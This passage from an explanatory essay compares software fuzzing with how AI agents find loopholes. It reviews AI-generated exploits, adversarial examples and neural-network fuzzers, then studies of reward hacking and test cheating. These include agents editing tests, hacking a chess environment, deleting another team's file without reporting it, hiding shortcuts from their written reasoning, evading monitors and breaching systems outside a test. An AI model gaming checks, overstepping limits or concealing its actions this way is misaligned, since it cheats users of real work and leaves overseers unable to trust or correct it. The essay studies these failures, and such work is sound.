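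Other tests show a similar jump. Carlini and colleagues had models try several hundred times to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, and Mythos Preview produced 181. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. All the models that Cheng and colleagues discuss could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could use them to run code of its choice with the standard setup, and it did so with 21 flaws. One other model did so with two flaws when guided by its developer's own software.

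These flaws were already public, so a model might have learned about some of the exploits in training, but that does not seem to explain every success. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that one of the test's developers had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. The developer knew of no public information about that technique.

By November 2026, exploits had become cheap to produce in bulk. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that each give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. If each exploit used a different vulnerability, the system exploited 55% of those it reproduced.

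Carlini and colleagues expect that defenses which merely make an attack tedious will lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect defenses that impose a hard barrier to remain important.

Attackers have begun to use these abilities. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. However, investigators cannot always tell how an attacker produced an exploit.

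## Rare but nearby errors in neural networks

Programmers wrote the rules of most of the software described so far, but a neural network learns its rules from examples. Developers often use one network to score the work of another. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers now usually ask a language model to judge whether another model's answer is harmful. If an agent pursues a score that a network assigns, every input the network scores wrongly is a possible loophole.

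The best-studied errors of this kind come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. The change to an image can be too small for a person to see.

Errors in a neural network can be rare, meaning that random sampling seldom finds them, and still be near an ordinary input, meaning that a small change to that input is enough to cause them. For example, a network can correctly classify 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph and still misclassify an image that looks identical to the original.

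### How a 1% error rate puts an error nearby

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colors at each pixel. Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount, typically about σ in size, to each number. The length of the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts, so noise on n numbers has a length of about σ√n, or 388σ for this image.

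Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this picture to work out how near the errors must be. Suppose a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, where μ is less than one half. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most

−σΦ^−1(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ^−1 is its inverse. For μ = 1%, Φ^−1(μ) is −2.33, so the bound is 2.33σ. At least half of the noisy copies have an error within 2.33σ, although the noise moved them about 167 times that distance.

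If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the noise typically changes each number by about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A change of length 2.33σ, spread evenly over the image, would alter each number by less than a sixth of a step.

The bound is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the answer. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image contains. If the boundary is a distance D from the original image, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−D/σ). Setting this probability to 1% gives D = 2.33σ. The other 150,527 directions account for nearly all the length of the noise.

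The errors of a real network can form any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the theorem behind the bound, shows that a flat boundary is the best case. For any shape, the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ^−1(μ) + ε/σ)

This equals one half when ε = −σΦ^−1(μ), which gives the bound. The theorem assumes nothing about how the network works, but Ford and colleagues do assume that noise never changes the correct label. For example, the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat" after noise is added.

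At a fixed error rate, the distance to the nearest error shrinks relative to the length of the noise as the number of dimensions grows. If a linear classifier has an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, its nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. For an input of three numbers, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, which is less than that distance. For the 3,072 numbers of a 32-by-32 image, its length is 5.54.

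### Why directed search finds what random search misses

In the flat-boundary example, noise produces an error about once in 100 tries, but the resulting image is visibly noisy. A change of about 2.3σ straight toward the boundary is enough to produce a misclassified image that looks like the original, but random search has almost no chance of finding one. Suppose each try changes the image by 4.65σ, twice the distance to the boundary, in a random direction. The change crosses the boundary only if it points within 60 degrees of the direction straight toward it. In 150,528 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to that one, so the chance is about one in 10^9,400.

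As with software, the failure probability depends on how a search generates its inputs. A directed search uses the network's *gradient* to choose how to change the input. The gradient shows how much the output would rise or fall if each input number increased slightly. An attacker computes it, moves the image a little toward a wrong answer and repeats. The gradient gives much more detailed feedback than the code coverage that AFL uses.

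Making errors rarer does little to move them away. The table applies the bound to a 224-by-224 image:

| Error rate in noise (μ) | Random tries per error, on average | Bound on median distance | Noise length divided by bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 6.00σ | 65 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 10^15 | 7.94σ | 49 |

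From the first row to the last, blind search becomes 10 trillion times harder, while the bound on the distance grows only 3.4 times.

Directed search still needs a usable gradient. Several published defenses for image classifiers made the gradient vanish, so standard attacks stopped finding errors. Ford and colleagues tested these defenses with random noise and found no improvement in error rates. The errors remained, but the defenses had removed the signal that guided attacks to them, much as a single four-byte comparison removes the signal that guides a fuzzer.

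### How real networks compare with the bound

Ford and colleagues tested five image classifiers, some trained on ordinary images and others on noisy or adversarial ones. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and ran a 200-step gradient search from each for a nearby error. The median distance to the errors found was close to the bound for all five networks. Since a search can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter.

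The theorem covers noisy images, but people usually care about clean ones. For clean images, the formula only gives a prediction that assumes a flat boundary, though most of the measured distances were close to the predicted ones. In one example, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur.

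A network trained on adversarial examples to read handwritten digits did not fit this pattern. It resisted small changes to clean images but misclassified 21.8% of images with heavy noise, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel toward black or white, which erases small changes. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a network can have a high error rate in noise without having errors close to clean images.

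Training on noise helps only to a limited extent. One network classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) gives an earlier version of the argument for an artificial data set, but cautions that the relationship may be more complicated for real images. Networks may still be able to become more robust, up to a point, without making fewer ordinary errors. However, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives cases where geometry alone guarantees nearby errors, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary test images.

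### Fuzzers for neural networks

Testers began to adapt fuzzing to neural networks in the late 2010s. Code coverage was of little use because a network performs nearly the same calculations on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one random input often ran all of a network's code. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of neurons (small units that each combine several numbers into one output) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. A single input typically covered less than 10% of a network's neurons.

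DeepXplore starts from an input on which several networks trained for the same task agree. It then uses gradients to change the input so that one network disagrees with the others and neurons that earlier tests had not activated become active. The networks serve as one another's oracle, as compilers do in differential testing. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, toward the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, averaging about one per second on a laptop.

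Odena and Goodfellow (2018) followed AFL more closely in *TensorFuzz*. Their fuzzer randomly changes inputs and keeps a new one if the network's internal values are far enough from those for every stored input. In one test, they trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula that could produce an invalid number. The fuzzer triggered the fault in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 tries each. A gradient would have been hard to use here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an output is to being invalid.

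In a second test, Odena and Goodfellow stored a classifier's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but the fuzzer found disagreements near 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none when given the same number of changes. These results suggest that feedback from inside a network can help the search, although they come from small digit classifiers and one of the faults was planted.

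### Does neuron coverage lead to errors?

DeepXplore searched directly for disagreements between networks as well as for neuron coverage, so its results do not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such successes probably come from the deliberate search for errors rather than from high coverage. Nearly full neuron coverage is also easy to reach. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 randomly chosen images of digits activated nearly every neuron in one classifier.

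In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard attacks to also increase neuron coverage. They generated more than 200,000 images for eight networks and compared coverage with the attacks' success. Only 2 of 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they do not conclude that it is useless.

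Coverage-guided methods may still find different errors from gradient-based attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that coverage-guided methods are less effective, but also reports that retraining a network on the results of gradient-based attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods find.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found problems with a leading successor to these measures, which tracks how widely neurons' outputs vary. Adding tests can reduce the measured coverage. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's developers avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, shuffling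 the same images changed the measured coverage by up to 10.42%. Kim and colleagues add that researchers still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks, which makes it hard to tell which measure works best.

The evidence for neuron coverage in language models is also weak. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Using neuron coverage to guide the search produced about 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses neuron coverage, keeping inputs that activate new neurons.

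A likely reason for these disappointing results is that crossing a neuron's threshold is a weaker sign of progress than reaching a new branch in a program. When AFL got past the first check in a JPEG decoder, it had satisfied a condition that every valid JPEG must meet. A neuron can exceed an arbitrary threshold without bringing the search any closer to an error.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

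Nearby errors remain common even in the networks that resist them best. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviews 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard:

| Test | Largest change per color value | Accuracy of most robust network, ordinary images | Its accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 8 of 255 steps | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
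| ImageNet (larger images, 1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more robust networks may now be possible. These figures may also overstate the robustness of the networks listed, because a stronger attack could find errors that the standard attacks missed.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a broader explanation for these errors. The researchers started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to a chosen class, such as cats. By one measure, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of a class varied in about ten. If the images that a network classifies as cats vary in almost every direction, any picture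 is likely to be close to one of them.

The number of directions alone does not prove this, since even a tiny ball extends in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues support the link with a simplified geometric model and measurements of 18 networks. The more robust networks tended to have fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than photographs do.

Their work also shows that a search that maximizes a learned score can find inputs that score higher than real examples. CLIP is a network that rates how well an image matches a caption. A real photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 for a caption such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Starting from noise, the gradient search produced images that scored at least 0.6, about twice the typical score of a real photograph.

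This kind of search is harder with text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients give less guidance. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches for attacks on language models as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and report that people still find better attacks by hand. Even so, repeatedly varying prompts at random can get past language models' safeguards. Language models that act as judges may also be vulnerable, but an agent that sees only a judge's score has no gradient to follow, so it must find such errors by trial and error or by understanding how the judge decides.

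## How often AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks

Evolutionary search is the AI method closest to fuzzing. It makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a *fitness function* and keeps the best as parents for the next generation. The fuzzer AFL works in much the same way, but keeps inputs that reach new code instead of candidates with high scores. Evolutionary search keeps bad solutions if they score well, so any flaw in the fitness function is a potential loophole.

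### Early evolutionary experiments

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move over land. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes a population of several hundred creatures made of blocks, each scored on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of developing clever limbs, and some added a somersault to travel farther. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 tests a second does more trials in one second than Sims's computer did in a generation of several hundred creatures.

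Other loopholes took even less searching. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score.

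GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs, took several generations to find a loophole in its fitness function. The function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which left nothing to compare, so the function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

A search can find a loophole more easily than an honest solution when more of the possible candidates exploit the loophole. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw a harmless version of this when they evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. Only a tiny part of the search space produces the textbook design, which makes a series of small, delicately balanced turns. A very large part produces robots that spin their way to the light, so this unexpected solution was much easier to find. The spinning robots still did what their designers wanted, so they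 were not exploiting a loophole.

Some loopholes take longer to find and are hard to use reliably. In *Back to Basics* (2018), researchers at the University of Freiburg used evolution to train neural networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert. One network found a series of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points. It scored nearly a million, while the previous record was around 24,000. The original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. *Back to Basics* lists no unusual scores after one hour of training. After five hours, one of the three results averaged 263,242 points, while the other two were below 17,000. The trick also depended on how a game began, and the network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games.

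These cases show that a limited search can find loopholes, but not how often it does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. DeepMind's list of specification gaming, which includes many early reinforcement-learning systems, has the same limitation. To measure a rate, researchers have to count every run, including those in which the system exploited no loophole.

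### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

Researchers often can't easily tell whether an agent solved a task or found a way around it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The tasks come from existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions may describe a function that should return 2 for a certain input, while the altered test requires 3. The agent can read and edit the tests, but it is told not to edit them and to follow the written description when the two conflict.

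OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, when researchers altered one test per task. It cheated on 54% when they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming puzzles with one altered test, it cheated on only 2.9%.

Zhong and colleagues normally let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this raised the average cheating rate across models only from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore did not depend on repeated submissions, although agents could use several tools before submitting anything.

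The wording of the instructions mattered far more. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under another, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from more than 85% to 33%. Letting agents hand a faulty task back to a human cut GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

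A low cheating rate doesn't show that an agent failed to find the loophole. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained two open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When prompts told the models to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, one model still exploited about 25% of cases, while the other exploited fewer than 5%.

Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won a normal game but hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

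Models also cheat when an honest solution exists. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 and other models cheated on its machine-learning research tasks. According to Zhong and colleagues, one method was to trick the scoring program by replacing the function that reads the clock.

### Rates for the models of late 2026

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent counted as cheating if it interfered with the scoring, met its goal by defeating the goal's purpose, or overstepped its limits. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte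 file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The discovery formula for fuzzing, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance of at least one case of cheating in n independent runs:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | At least one case in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% | 99.97% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% | 98.5% | almost certain |
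| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% | 99.98% | almost certain |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 99.9% | almost certain | almost certain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |

Cheating rates vary greatly between models, even within one company. But even the lowest rate, 0.8%, would produce an average of eight cases in a thousand runs, so some cheating is very likely when someone runs an agent thousands of times.

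The lowest rate, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, is also the least certain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had a single variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and 0.8% would be exactly one case. There were probably more runs than that, because a rate of 4.1% does not correspond to a whole number of cases in 125, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate may still be based on very few cases. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. At those two limits, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 70% and 99.97%, respectively.

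The calculation also assumes that the runs are a random mix of tasks like the 25 scenarios. Suppose an agent cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average rate is 0.8%, so a random mix of 100 tasks has a 55% chance of including at least one case of cheating. But if a company picks one of the 25 scenarios at random and runs it 100 times, its chance of seeing any cheating is only about 4%, because cheating is almost certain to appear in the vulnerable scenario and never appears in the others.

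Agents that share their work are not independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

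Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, with 34% of agents cheating despite the rejection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a group like this, one agent's search can spread a loophole to many agents that would not have found or used it alone.

### Planted loopholes and accidental ones

Researchers often build loopholes into test scenarios, because otherwise they might run an agent many times without learning whether it would use one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets up programming tasks in which agents can easily cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

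Such a test measures how often an agent cheats when a loophole is within reach. How often it cheats in ordinary work also depends on how many of its tasks have loopholes. For example, an agent might cheat in 50% of test runs. If one in ten of its ordinary tasks had a loophole that was as easy to use, it would cheat on about 5% of them. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real one. Ordinary tasks can also contain loopholes that no test designer has thought of.

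AI systems exploit loopholes less often in some tests where the shortcuts resemble those in everyday work. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step tasks that use software tools. The agents can skip a check, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the function that evaluates them. Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

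Some evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to measure ability instead of honesty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit which systems a model may attack and how. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a run counts as cheating if the model tries a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the attempt works. All the models that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the rates:

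| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and it thinks training methods account for much of the difference in cheating rates. It used a language model to search the records for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

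The security company Dreadnode found much more cheating in a similar setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes 1,518 runs, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 hacking tasks and three prompts. With the basic prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. A prompt that listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles the prediction in Arbital's "Nearest unblocked strategy" that forbidding one option moves an optimizer to another.

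Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in only 0.3% of records from a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. The two figures are hard to compare because NIST searched old records from a different mix of models and counted only successful cheating that a person had confirmed. NIST also warns that its figures cover only what its tool detected and are not an absolute measure of how any model behaves.

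### When agents stop mentioning their shortcuts

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check it for signs of cheating, but training can remove this evidence. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

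A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone who judged this training run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

Evolutionary search had produced a similar result years earlier. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. After Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying,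 so some passed the test by luck. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast the organisms copied themselves in their normal environment.

AISI also found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, even though nobody had asked them to hide it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterward, models did not always acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some may have misunderstood the rules.

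Automated monitors also miss much of the cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half the cases and raises no false alarms, an agent that cheats in 10% of runs will appear to cheat in 5%. As with fuzzing, the measured rate depends on both what the search finds and how well the oracle (here, the monitor) detects it.

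### How extreme the loopholes are

Most of the loopholes in these studies are ordinary shortcuts. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They sometimes wrote programs that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer accordingly. They also changed how the program compares two values so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one, which takes some ingenuity but still only produces a program that passes its tests without working.

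Reports from users describe a similar mix, with a few much more serious cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them by severity:

| Severity | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Negligible (no real damage) | 40.7% |
| Minor (recoverable loss) | 38.1% |
| Significant (real cost to recover) | 17.1% |
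| Severe (irreversible or critical harm) | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 0.7% |

Only 6.0% of the reports fall under reward hacking, while 43.4% describe agents that did more than the user wanted. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a suspicious test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how severe loopholes usually are. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because the site does not count the tasks that went well.

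METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concentrates on more worrying cases. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent overstepped its limits and deceived people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Some incidents were almost as severe as the actions an agent would need to take to keep copies of itself running without permission. METR thinks the agents' observed abilities fall well short of keeping such copies running against a determined effort to shut them down.

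AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, got into systems outside the test. Krentsel and colleagues cite this incident. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

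## Testing the analogy between fuzzers and AI agents

AI agents exploit loopholes often enough to refute the strongest form of the bounded-search objection, that no realistic search ever finds one. This finding does not depend on fuzzing. Researchers planted many of those loopholes where agents could easily find them, and some agents may have learned such shortcuts in training. Fuzzing strengthens the case only if premises 2 to 6 hold, because they connect crude search in software to an agent's choice of plan.

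### Whether failures are common enough

Premise 2 is that fuzzing works because failures are either common or have clear signs leading to them. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) describes a program whose failures are neither. The program takes one kilobyte of input, so it has about 10^2400 possible inputs, and it misbehaves on 10^100 of them. A random input therefore has about a 10^−2300 chance of triggering the misbehavior. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find it before the end of the universe, though someone who understood the program might find it.

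If all real flaws were this rare, the Wisconsin team's random characters would have crashed nothing.

A skeptic could object that fuzzers report only the flaws they can find, so their totals don't show what share of all flaws a crude search would reach. Each new flaw also takes more searching than the last. These limits matter little for an agent in a new task, because it needs only one loophole. They matter more where developers have already removed the common loopholes, or where a proof rules out a whole class of failure, as in the verified parts of CompCert. Premise 2 is therefore safest for systems that nobody has searched before.

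### How far goals resemble software

People write goals much as they write programs, with ordinary cases in mind, and then test them on the cases they thought of. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and in the second, a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge even if the reward is reasonable.

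The second kind is often a software flaw. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that had to repair programs or write missing functions. Some looked up the official repair in the project's version history, and others copied a finished function from a leftover build folder. The goal was sensible, but the developers had left the answers where the agents could find them. Premise 3 applies almost literally to tasks like these.

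The resemblance is also weaker because a bad memory access anywhere in a program can cause a crash, whereas a loophole must both violate the designers' intention and score well. If one plan in 1,000 violates the intention, and one in 1,000 of those outscores the plans that don't, only one plan in a million is a loophole.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both factors. They trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, using a second language model as a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges have odd weaknesses. Some accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 of these patterns and calculated each one's *exposure*:

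exposure = responses per training step × chance that the model produces the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

This has the same form as pdn, the expected number of flaw reports from a fuzzer. But a fuzzer reports a flaw only if its oracle detects the failure, whereas an agent benefits from a loophole only if the judge doesn't detect it.

Exposure predicted the outcome well. Twelve of the 36 main training runs led to exploitation, and in all 12 the pattern the model adopted first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge accepted that pattern more readily than any other in only six of these runs. Knowing a checker's worst flaw is therefore not enough to predict which flaw an agent will exploit. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model trained against it learned to exploit it.

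Laws and regulations also resemble goals written by fallible people. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32 of these, they used real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers or regulators had later closed, and removed the fixes. One such loophole was the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. A language model proposed strategies based on the rules and the scoring method, without being told to look for loopholes.

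A fairly crude search, in which the model generated all its strategies in one pass with no feedback, rediscovered 53.75% of the historical loopholes. But all 32 regulations had a known loophole, so the result does not show how often rules have one. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of some of these loopholes.

Premise 3 is well supported where software computes the score and plausible for written rules. Nobody has measured how many ordinary goals contain a loophole worth exploiting.

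### How many options each search tries

Premise 4 compares the search power of agents and fuzzers. One measure is the number of trials. *Optimization*, an article on the forum LessWrong, expresses search power in bits. If only one random try in a million would match a result, that result represents log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Keeping the best of n random candidates yields roughly log2(n) bits.

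The table applies this measure and the discovery formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to five searches. The ten million sessions are a hypothetical example of mass deployment.

| Search | Trials | Bits | Chance if p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in a million | If p is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent weighing 50 plans | 50 | 5.6 | 4.9% | 0.005% | 0.000005% |
| One training run by Lyu and colleagues | 76,800 | 16.2 | almost certain | 7.4% | 0.008% |
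| Six hours of fuzzing at 1,000 tests a second | 21.6 million | 24.4 | almost certain | almost certain | 2.1% |
| Ten million sessions with 50 plans each | 500 million | 28.9 | almost certain | almost certain | 39% |
| One day of OSS-Fuzz in 2017 | 10 trillion | 43.2 | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |

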